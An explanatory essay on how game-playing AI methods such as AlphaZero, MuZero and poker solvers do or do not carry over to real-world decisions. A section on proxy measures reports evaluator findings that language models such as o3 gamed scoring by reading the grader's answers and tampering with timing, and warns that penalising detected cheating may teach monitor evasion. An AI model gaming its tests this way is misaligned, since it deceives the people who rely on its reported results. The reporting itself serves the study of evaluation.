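More trials help only if their results are informative. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate and practice resembles the situations the learner will meet later, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues by hand without washing between them, which gave them the disease, so seeing more patients would only have made him more confident in his predictions.

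The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied errors in expert judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters whose snap decisions were often right. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition if the environment is regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen, and if the expert has had prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but they argued that long-range political forecasting fails the first, so practice does little to improve it.

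Their conditions concern people, but they apply to learning programs too. Self-play can supply almost unlimited practice. It can't make politics regular.

Delay makes feedback less useful even when it is accurate. If a school reform raises graduation rates eight years later, the government will have changed many other things by then, and may have left office. A chess program also gets its result only at the end of the game, but a game takes seconds, and the program can replay the position with a different move.

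Confounding is a separate problem, in which a third factor influences both the action and the outcome. For years, studies of medical records suggested that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause. But women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to hormones or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years, the researchers stopped the trial early, having found more heart disease among the women on hormones. Governments can rarely randomise a reform this way, though Oregon did in 2008, when it allocated scarce places in its public health insurance programme by lottery.

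Experiments can also cause irreversible harm. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 on the same morning, and all six suffered organ failure within hours. Researchers testing a risky new drug now usually treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next. This precaution prevents them from running those trials in parallel, which was one of the two ways AlphaZero's developers saved time.

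### Learning more from each trial

Researchers have reduced the number of trials that learning programs need, sometimes by a lot. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero. After about two hours of practice on each of 26 Atari games, it reached a median score of 109% of that of human testers, who had practised for about as long.

Most of EfficientZero's changes to MuZero extract more information from the same play. MuZero's model has little to learn from when rewards are rare, so EfficientZero also corrects the model at every step by comparing its predicted next state with the state computed from the actual next screen. It predicts the total reward over several steps instead of exactly when each reward arrives, and it searches again with the current network when it reuses old recordings.

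EfficientZero performed about as well as DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, with one five-hundredth of the data. MuZero used 50,000 times as much data as EfficientZero but also scored far higher, so that ratio overstates EfficientZero's gain in efficiency. A 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, extended the approach to simulated robot control and beat the leading alternative on 50 of 66 tasks.

Two hours of Atari is probably around a hundred games, and many laboratories could run a hundred experiments. But those two hours also contain about 100,000 decisions, many with feedback within seconds. A laboratory that made one decision a day would need about 274 years to make as many. Reaching the top level in a hard game still takes a lot of computing and practice. In 2019, David Wu's KataGo cut the computing needed to learn Go by a factor of about 50, but its main training run still took around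 four million games.

### Learning from records

Hospitals, companies and governments have records of past decisions, and a program can learn from them without new trials. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, equivalent to about 18 years of play. After this training alone, it was better than 84% of ranked human players. In a simplified test, agents that learned only from records had an Elo rating of 936, those that learned only by playing reached 149, and those that did both reached 1,540. Without human examples, a StarCraft program is unlikely to learn to use aircraft, because building them and using them badly is worse than not building them.

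Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one Go network on expert games and another by self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training.

Imitation at least keeps a program close to what people have tried, but a program that looks for better decisions must estimate the value of actions that the records may not contain. Jeen removed every leftward move from the records of a point moving around a maze and trained two programs on the rest. A standard program overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither of its two goals, while a more cautious one, which lowered its estimates for actions missing from the records, reached both.

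Learning cautiously from records doesn't remove confounding. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on hospital records, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than other patients. Those patients had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma might have died without that care. Records can therefore replace new trials only until someone wants to do something different from what the records show, which requires a trial.

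### Robots that practise in the real world

Robots are a middle case, because an attempt usually takes seconds and a failure often means only a dropped object. In 2018, Google used seven robot arms to attempt 580,000 grasps, in about 800 robot-hours over four months. The arms then succeeded at 96% of grasps on objects they had not handled before.

Later robots needed much less practice. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer. The robot began on its back and learned to roll over, stand and walk in an hour, without a simulator. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues reported that robot arms had learned tasks such as fitting parts onto a computer motherboard in one to two and a half hours, with nearly perfect success rates. People provided demonstrations and corrected the arms during practice.

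Going from 800 hours to two is about a 400-fold reduction. However, Google's arms learned to pick up unfamiliar objects, while each of the later policies learned one task. The robots also practised where falls and mistakes did little damage. A surgical robot couldn't start learning on patients this way, because its mistakes could injure them.

### Automated laboratories

The remaining option is to run more experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the results informed the next batch. The system ran 36,000 reactions, which would have taken almost a century at one a day, and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

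AlphaZero played 44 million games, more than a thousand times as many as the 36,000 reactions in GPT-5's experiments. The gap is wider in how often each could adjust to results. The reactions came in only six rounds, so GPT-5 could change course only a few times, whereas AlphaZero updated its network 700,000 times. It is impressive that so few rounds were enough. GPT-5 had presumably learned a good deal of biochemistry from text, which replaced many of the experiments that a program starting from nothing would have needed.

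Better measurement can also help. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that varies its chemical mixtures continuously and measures them every half second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as their earlier method.

Running experiments faster helps only if the automated feedback is correct. In 2023, Berkeley's A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days and reported making 41 new materials. Other chemists argued that the automated analysis of its X-ray measurements was wrong and that the lab had made no new materials.

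Automation also speeds up only the stages that a laboratory can perform. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Clinical Research News that the company's fastest programmes had produced a drug candidate from scratch in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

If EfficientZero's 500-fold reduction in data applied to AlphaZero's 44 million games, which is a generous assumption, 88,000 trials would still be needed. A thousand laboratories each running one trial a day would finish in three months. If each trial lasted a year, like rentosertib's, the same laboratories would take 88 years. At 320 patients per trial, they would also need 28 million patients, but only a few million people in the world have the disease rentosertib targets.

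## Clear win conditions and goals that are hard to score

A program can learn from its trials only if something scores the results. Games have a score, usually a single number at the end, and that number is enough to train a program to make a hundred or more decisions well.

### How one result trains every move

A Go program receives a win or loss signal only after the last move. Working out how much each earlier move contributed to the result is called the *credit assignment* problem.

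The crudest solution, which the original AlphaGo used in self-play, gives every move in a won game the same credit. Good moves turn up more often in won games than in lost ones, so over enough games their probability rises. But if a move raises a player's chance of winning only from 50% to 51%, telling that improvement apart from luck takes roughly 20,000 games with the move and another 20,000 without it. Programs do play on this scale. Ataraxos, which beat a four-time world champion at the board game Stratego, played 163 million games against itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins (Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) quotes the details).

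A value function makes better use of each game. It works like the win probability that some broadcasters show during a football match, a running forecast that rises and falls as play goes on. Training nudges each forecast towards a target:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

where α, the step size, is a small number, here 0.1. The target can be the final result, as in AlphaZero, or the program's own forecast at a later position. Suppose a program wins a game, which counts as 1 (a loss would be 0), and had made forecasts at three points along the way.

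| Position | Forecast during the game | After training on the result | After training on the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Move 80 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Move 140 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Training on the result raises all three estimates. One win is weak evidence about move 20, but if the program wins half its games from there, losses in other games will pull the estimate back down to 0.50. Training on the next forecast is less noisy, because it ignores luck later in the game, but it copies any mistakes in that forecast. The win also takes more games to affect earlier estimates. This game changes the estimate for move 140, the next game to pass through that position changes the estimate for move 80, and so on. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which reached the level of human experts in the 1990s, learned from successive forecasts.

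The forecasts also show when the game turned. The program's chances of winning fell between moves 20 and 80, so it probably made a mistake there even though it won. Its chances then doubled between moves 80 and 140. Many learning programs use such changes to decide which moves to reinforce, so a good move can get credit even in a lost game.

Training on a single score at the end of each game can produce superhuman play, but not necessarily perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu) tested AlphaZero's method on Connect Four and Chomp, two games in which a computer can work out the best move exactly. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar with one poisoned square, and a winning player must leave the opponent in a theoretically lost position after every move. AlphaZero played both games strongly but kept making imperfect moves. Adding the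 known best moves to its training led to perfect games on one size of Chomp board, but only delayed its first mistake in Connect Four. Nobody has a list of perfect moves for Go or for open-ended work such as running a hospital, so this kind of training isn't available there.

### Winning by half a point

A clear win condition still leaves a choice about what to maximise. AlphaGo's first network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, which is a different goal from beating them. Self-play then adjusted the network towards "the correct goal of winning games" (Silver, 2016), with no extra reward for larger wins.

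Suppose AlphaGo must choose between two moves. One wins 99% of the time by half a point, and otherwise loses by half a point. The other wins 90% of the time by 20.5 points, and otherwise loses by 10.5. The average margins are 0.49 points and 17.4 points. AlphaGo would choose the first move. A program trained to maximise its average margin would choose the second, and would lose ten times as many games.

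This explains some, but probably not all, of the moves that commentators found slack when AlphaGo was ahead. Michael Redmond, a professional player who reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself, often saw the winning side let a lead of one or two points shrink to half a point by the end of the game. Those moves gave up points without making the win any safer. A simpler explanation is that once every reasonable move wins, training a program only on winning gives it no basis for choosing among them.

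Developers can change this. Go gives White bonus points to make up for moving second, and AlphaGo Zero trained with a fixed bonus of 7.5. A later program called SAI instead estimates how its chance of winning would change with *x* extra points:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the program's estimated lead in points (not the step size from before), and β measures how decisive each point is. With a lead of 2 points and β = 1, the chance of winning is 88%. If SAI calculates that chance as if it had to give away 10 points, the result falls to 0.03%, which pushes it toward a bigger win. SAI gave away fewer points than Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method.

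AlphaGo's objective suits someone playing for a trophy, while the other suits someone playing for money per point. Programs trained on the two objectives will play differently, even under the same rules and against the same opponent.

### When a proxy measure replaces the goal

Outside games, people often can't score the goal itself, so they use a *proxy measure*, a quantity they can measure instead. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a school's exam results may be a fair guide to its teaching until its funding depends on them and teachers start drilling pupils on past papers.

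Learning programs are especially prone to this because they search so thoroughly for ways to raise the score. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training a program on this score, on the assumption that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

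Rewards for intermediate steps are tempting because they ease the credit assignment problem. As DeepMind (2020) points out, they can also change which strategy is best, unless they take a particular form. Andrew Ng and colleagues described that form in 1999. Choose a measure of progress Φ, such as distance along the course, and when the boat moves from state s to state s′, pay it

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

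where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the boat gains exactly as much by moving forwards as it loses by moving backwards, so a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners the points for a target were never taken back, and circling paid. The formula protects the original goal even if Φ is a poor measure of progress, though a poor one may slow learning down. It still needs an original goal that somebody can score, such as finishing the race.

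Newer systems can game a score even when, unlike the boat program, they can describe what people wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers tests of o3, an OpenAI language model, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. It wrote one that retrieved the answer the scoring software had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

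On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on one set of tasks as on another, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program in the first set. It received no reward for its scores in these tests, so it most likely learned the habit in training, where such tricks were rewarded.

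Cheating by a model can make a test nearly useless to the people running it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in 50% of attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and METR considered none of the three figures robust, according to eWEEK's report on the test (2026).

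Newer models vary widely in how often they game their scoring. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in tests the AI safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. So developers can apparently greatly reduce the problem. However, METR had warned that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and a low measured rate can't entirely rule that out.

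AlphaZero could not alter its scorer because it could only make legal moves. An AI that writes and runs its own code can take many more actions, some of which may alter the software that grades it.

### Three reasons a goal can be hard to score

Some goals are hard to measure at all, such as choosing a research problem worth years of work, which has no answer key. Hassabis discussed this choice in a February 2026 conversation at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He said that taste, which he broke down into intuition and creativity, was "probably the hardest thing for machines to be able to mimic". He thought machines would need to do experiments themselves to develop it, as graduate students do, and left open whether they would succeed.

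An obvious substitute is to ask people which ideas they like and use their ratings as the reward. Govindan Rangarajan, the institute's director, objected that this averages people's opinions and so produces nothing interesting. He suggested apprenticing a model to one outstanding scientist instead. The ratings might then be more distinctive, but they would still be a proxy, and a model could learn to please the scientist without learning to choose good problems. Rangarajan was more hopeful about mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong.

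Other goals can be measured, but too late to be of much use. Hassabis said a new drug takes ten years to develop on average. A value function is meant to forecast such delayed results, but a drug company gets very few results to check its forecasts against.

Companies and regulators therefore use early measurements as forecasts, and these can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when a large American trial counted deaths in 1989, patients taking either of two of these drugs were dying at about two and a half times the rate of those on a placebo. A learning program rewarded for regular heartbeats would have learned to prescribe those drugs.

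Finally, a goal may combine several values that people can measure separately but have no agreed way to trade against each other. Quanta Magazine contrasted AlphaZero's simple reward with the objective of a driverless car, which has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life. Suppose one route saves a minute per trip and adds one chance in 500 million of killing somebody. If the car always takes it, passengers save about 950 years for each additional death. Better sensors won't settle whether that is a good trade, but any single reward that includes both time and safety implies an answer, whether or not the engineers thought about it.

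People sometimes set such exchange rates explicitly. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $13.2 million when judging road and safety projects. A program can often make progress without an exchange rate by discarding any route that is both slower and more dangerous than another. Choosing among the remaining routes is difficult, especially when the people affected would choose different rates.

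### Measures that companies already use

Much work outside games still has usable measures of success. Companies track profit, hospitals track survival, and factories track error rates. OpenAI wrote, even in its account of the CoastRunners boat, that easily measured proxies often work well. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres by up to 40%, and energy use can be measured directly with an electricity meter.

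Recent AI systems have also done best where progress is easy to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement. This fits the view that clear scores matter, though the agents were also weaker at stealth and modelling adversaries, which may be difficult for other reasons.

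Even good measures of a company's success can lead to different decisions. Suppose an expansion has a 60% chance of tripling a company's value and a 40% chance of bankrupting it. On average it raises the company's value by 80%, so a program that maximises expected value would go ahead, while one that maximises the chance of survival would not. AlphaGo involved a similar choice between margin and victory, but the rules of Go define winning, and no rule does so for a company.

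Customer service is a reasonable test because companies measure it thoroughly. In *When AI Plays for Points*, Smith (2026) imagines an AI that earns points for closing support tickets quickly and learns to close them before solving the customer's problem. Smith proposes also checking other outcomes, such as how often customers come back with the same issue.

The Swedish payments company Klarna had that check in place when it moved much of its customer service to a chatbot. In February 2024 it announced that the chatbot was handling two-thirds of its chats after one month. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and satisfaction was about the same as with human staff. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

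In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the chatbot, and its measures may well have been accurate for the simple requests that make up most of the volume. But repeat inquiries can fall because customers give up as well as because their problems are solved. Nor could Klarna learn from any of the figures how much quality it should be willing to lose to save $40 million.

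## Limited lists of moves and problems without one

Scoring attempts is useful only if a program can come up with attempts to score. This is easy in board games because the rules determine every legal move. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves.

### One output for every move

AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, each giving the probability of one move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues arranged them as 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares. Fifty-six are moves in a straight line (one to seven squares in any of eight directions), eight are knight's jumps, and nine are pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. Go needs 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

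In a typical chess position, more than 99% of these outputs stand for illegal moves. The program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1, a step called *masking*. Even when AlphaZero plays randomly at the start of training, it makes only legal moves, and the worst outcome is a lost game.

Masking also changes what the network learns. Huang and Ontañón (2020) give a small example in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. A network gives four actions equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. If the third action is invalid, masking replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the other three rise to 33%. Suppose the program now takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Training then changes the scores in proportion to these amounts:

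| | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the invalid action keeps its old score, so the program can still use it in states where it is valid.

The usual alternative is to let the program attempt anything and penalise invalid actions. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. A program that picks a map square at random has a 1 in 8 chance of finding a unit it can command on the smallest map, and a 1 in 288 chance on the largest. Programs trained with masks averaged 40 points on all four sizes of map. The best program trained with penalties matched them on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 point on the larger ones.

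Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Imagine a program that has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training keeps making it less likely there. But the same network parameters determine the probability of "descend" everywhere, so it also falls at the staircase, which the program hasn't reached yet. Under certain assumptions, the probability when the program first gets there is at most

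e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push from training so far. With 10 actions and K = 5, the program would descend on fewer than one in 1,400 tries. OpenAI ran into something similar with its Dota 2 program. Berner and colleagues report that when they gave it a new action, it sometimes quickly learned never to use it.

Zabounidis and colleagues also trained a network to predict which actions are valid. Using its predictions instead of the true list lowered a program's score only from 43.9 to 43.2, but the training still required the true list. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) considers cases where nobody can compute the list beforehand. It objects that penalties for invalid actions mix a fixed fact (the action is invalid) with a reward that varies by chance. This makes it hard to distinguish an invalid action from an unlucky one when the score is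 low.

### Cutting large action spaces down

Video games have far more actions than board games.

| Game | Actions available at one step | Format of the program's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Up to 18 | One choice |
| Chess | About 35 | One choice from 4,672 outputs |
| Go | About 250 | One choice from 362 outputs |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 on average, depending on the character | Four choices |
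| StarCraft II | About 10^26 | Seven choices, made in turn |

No network could have 10^26 outputs, so designers split each action into parts. In Dota 2, OpenAI's program chose a main action (such as attack), a short delay, a target unit and a position on a small grid. With up to 30 main actions, 4 delays, 189 units and 81 positions, there are 1,837,080 combinations, but scoring each part separately takes only 30 + 4 + 189 + 81 = 304 outputs. Hand-written filters also removed unavailable main actions, such as spells that were still recharging, which left about eight at a typical step in the matches against the world champions.

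AlphaStar chose the parts of each action in order, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning StarCraft from recorded games, lists the seven parts: what to do, when to act next, whether to queue the order, whether to repeat it, which units should carry it out, which unit to target, and which point on the map to target. AlphaStar picked the units one at a time, up to 64. Much of the 10^26 comes from this step, because 64 units have about 2 × 10^19 possible subsets.

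Such totals are a poor guide to difficulty. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced a version of the game for researchers, counts about 10^8 actions because it includes points and clicks on a screen. Vinyals and colleagues also note that many different actions in AlphaStar's format have similar or identical effects. For example, sending 63 soldiers up a hill has much the same effect as sending 64.

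Designers also removed options. OpenAI's program could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters, called heroes, and the matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once. The program followed hand-written rules for which items to buy and in what order to improve each hero's abilities. There are about 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes, compared with about 2 × 10^16 from all 117. OpenAI calculated in advance its program's chance of winning with each of the 4.9 million.

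*Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reduced StarCraft to 44 commands, such as "build pylon", "scout" and "attack". This makes learning much easier, but a program with only one attack command can't learn to attack from two sides.

DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to play the full game, so it used human replays to narrow the choices. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human players, and DeepMind then penalised it during self-play for straying far from what it had learned. DeepMind sometimes also rewarded it for following the order in which a human player had produced their first 20 buildings and units. AlphaGo Zero had needed no such help, but even a random move in Go puts a stone on the board, while a random order in StarCraft rarely does anything useful.

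### Small and large worlds

Even the 10^26 actions in StarCraft form a list, because the game's developers determined what each one can do. In open-ended work, someone has to think of the options, and their possible consequences can't all be listed.

The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar distinction in the 1950s, between small and large worlds. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) explains it with two proverbs that Savage used. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large one there are some bridges they can't cross until they come to them.

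Savage invented Bayesian decision theory. To use it, a person lists the available options and the possible states of the world, gives each state a probability and each outcome a value, and chooses the option with the highest average value. Many economists treat this as the only rational way to make decisions. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) defends Savage's own view that applying the theory outside a small world would be "preposterous".

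Binmore argues that Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another. To achieve this, people have to imagine every piece of information they might receive, work out what they would then believe, and adjust their beliefs until they are all consistent. They can't do this if they don't know what they might find out. Isaac Newton, for example, could hardly have allowed for the discovery that a photon can be in two places at once.

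Binmore counts a game as a small world "almost by definition". This includes Go, even though it has too many lines of play for anyone to examine them all. A world can also be hard to survey because it has possibilities that nobody has thought of. Search and value functions help only with the first difficulty, since looking ahead in a simulator can't reveal an event that the simulator leaves out.

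Some business problems are small worlds in this sense. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) applies masking to factory schedules, where jobs arrive at random and machines break down. The options keep changing, but software can always list them because each one assigns a waiting job to a working machine. There is no comparable list of options for deciding what the factory should make.

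### A bicycle shop's decision

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop can afford to either open a second branch or enlarge the repair workshop. The owner thinks demand next year has a 60% chance of being strong and a 40% chance of being weak, and estimates the profit in each case.

| | Strong demand (60%) | Weak demand (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second branch | £50,000 | −£30,000 | £18,000 |
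| Larger workshop | £20,000 | £5,000 | £14,000 |

An owner who cares only about average profit should open the branch. If a gloomy forecast then lowers the chance of strong demand to 50%, the branch averages £10,000 and the workshop £12,500, so the workshop is the better choice. So far this is a small world. The owner can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to calculate how far to move from 60%, and a learning program could practise the decision millions of times.

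Then an employee suggests servicing bicycles for food-delivery companies. This option was always available, but it wasn't in the table, and no calculation on the table would have produced it. It also raises questions that the columns don't cover, such as whether the delivery companies will switch to electric mopeds.

Next, the city announces a bicycle-hire scheme. The scheme would probably hurt sales at a second branch, but hire bicycles need repairs, so it could make the workshop more valuable. The owner had given this event no probability. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the possibilities on a list, but it can't add a missing one. A column headed "anything else" would make the list complete, but the owner wouldn't know what profits to write in it.

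Binmore thinks Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any other, but he objects to treating it as the answer to every decision. The bicycle shop is a fair example of why, because its table is useful only until someone thinks of a better option that isn't in it.

### Language models as a source of options

A world can be large even if it allows only a few basic actions. Minecraft has only a few controls, but Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* notes that the game has no single quest, so players decide what to build. Similarly, a keyboard has about a hundred keys, and people can use it to type any business plan. Neither the player nor the writer has a list of options worth considering.

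Language models partly fill that gap. A model writes by choosing from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and parts of words, so it too has one output for each item on a list. Twenty choices in a row can produce 10^100 different messages, nearly all gibberish. Nobody has to write out the sensible ones, because training on human text concentrates the probability on them, much as replays steered AlphaStar towards sensible orders.

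Minecraft provides some evidence that this works. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built an agent, Voyager, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed the next task and wrote a short program to carry it out, and the agent saved the working programs for later use. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with tasks in a random order, the number of items fell by 93%. However, people have written a great deal about Minecraft, and a model's suggestions may be much worse in fields they have written less about.

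Language models playing chess can keep trying the same few moves, besides attempting illegal ones as Gemini did in the games it forfeited. In *VAM* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose from a list of legal moves in its instructions. If a batch of attempts didn't include the move that a chess engine rated best, they deleted the moves already tried from the list and prompted the model again. The model learned faster and played better in the end than models trained by the standard methods. This suggests that a language model still benefits from having a complete list of moves where one exists.

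For the bicycle shop, a language model would quite likely suggest servicing delivery bikes. It could add rows and some columns to the owner's table, but its profit figures would be guesses.

A model can also act on its suggestions through the software that people use, by writing code, sending email or operating a mouse and keyboard. OSWorld tests this with 369 computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. People completed about 72% of them. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model completed 14.9% using only screenshots. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test. An agent with this much freedom can also act outside its intended task, because nothing like the rules of chess prevents it.

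## Poker and hidden information

Poker has exact rules and a short list of moves, but each player sees only part of the state. It is therefore a good test of how hidden information alone affects a game's suitability for AI. Poker researcher Noam Brown told Quanta Magazine, "Most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information."

Researchers have mostly worked on heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player version of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any amount up to the chips they have left. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of decision points at more than 10^160, compared with about 10^170 for Go. The two games are similar in size, so size doesn't explain why poker needed new methods.

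### Why a hand has no value of its own

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 in the pot and all the shared cards are on the table. Alice's hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she knows which. She can bet $100 or not. If she bets, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by adding $100 of his own. If he calls, they compare cards.

Alice should bet her winning hands. The table shows how she does if she also bets some of her losing hands, which is bluffing.

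| Share of losing hands Alice bets | Bob's best reply to a bet | Value to Alice of betting a winning hand | Alice's average over all hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fold | $100 | $50 |
| Half | Folding and calling are equally good | $100 if he folds, $200 if he calls | $75 |
| All | Call | $200 | $50 |

Alice does best by bluffing with half her losing hands, a strategy that requires no psychology. If she never bluffed, Bob would never pay to see her good hands. When she bluffs at this rate, two-thirds of her bets are made with winning hands, so Bob loses $100 on two calls out of three, wins $200 on the third, and breaks even.

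In poker, the same winning hand in the same position can be worth $100 or $200, depending on how the player would play losing hands. Brown and Sandholm conclude in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to take it. AlphaZero's search doesn't account for this because it gives each position a single value.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm's later paper on six-player poker, shows the failure in a game of rock-paper-scissors where one player chooses first in secret. A program choosing first might search one move ahead using the assumption that the opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an expected value of zero, so the program has no reason not to play rock every time, and an opponent who notices will play paper.

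*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is then to play 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. But against an opponent who plays that way, all three moves are worth zero on average, so a program can't work out the proportions from the moves' values.

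### What an equilibrium guarantees

When both players use those proportions, they are in *equilibrium*, which means neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time.

In two-player zero-sum games, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat. In a fair game, both players average zero at equilibrium. By the definition of equilibrium, the opponent can't do better than zero by switching to another strategy. Because the game is zero-sum, the first player's average therefore can't fall below zero.

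The guarantee covers averages, so an equilibrium player can still lose a hand or a whole evening. It also doesn't ensure a win. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only ties, on average, with somebody who nearly always plays rock. Playing paper would win far more, but it would give up the guarantee, because the opponent could switch to scissors. Researchers therefore judge a strategy by its *exploitability*, the amount it would lose on average to the opponent best suited to beating it.

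### Learning from regret

*Regret matching* is a simple way for a program to approach an equilibrium. After each round, the program calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the one it took, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. It then plays each action with a probability proportional to that action's total, counting negative totals as zero.

| Round | Program plays | Opponent plays | Total regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Next probabilities |
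|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In round 1 the program lost a point. Paper would have tied, one point better, and scissors would have won, two points better. The probabilities happen to be even after three rounds in this example, but in practice they keep changing for a long time.

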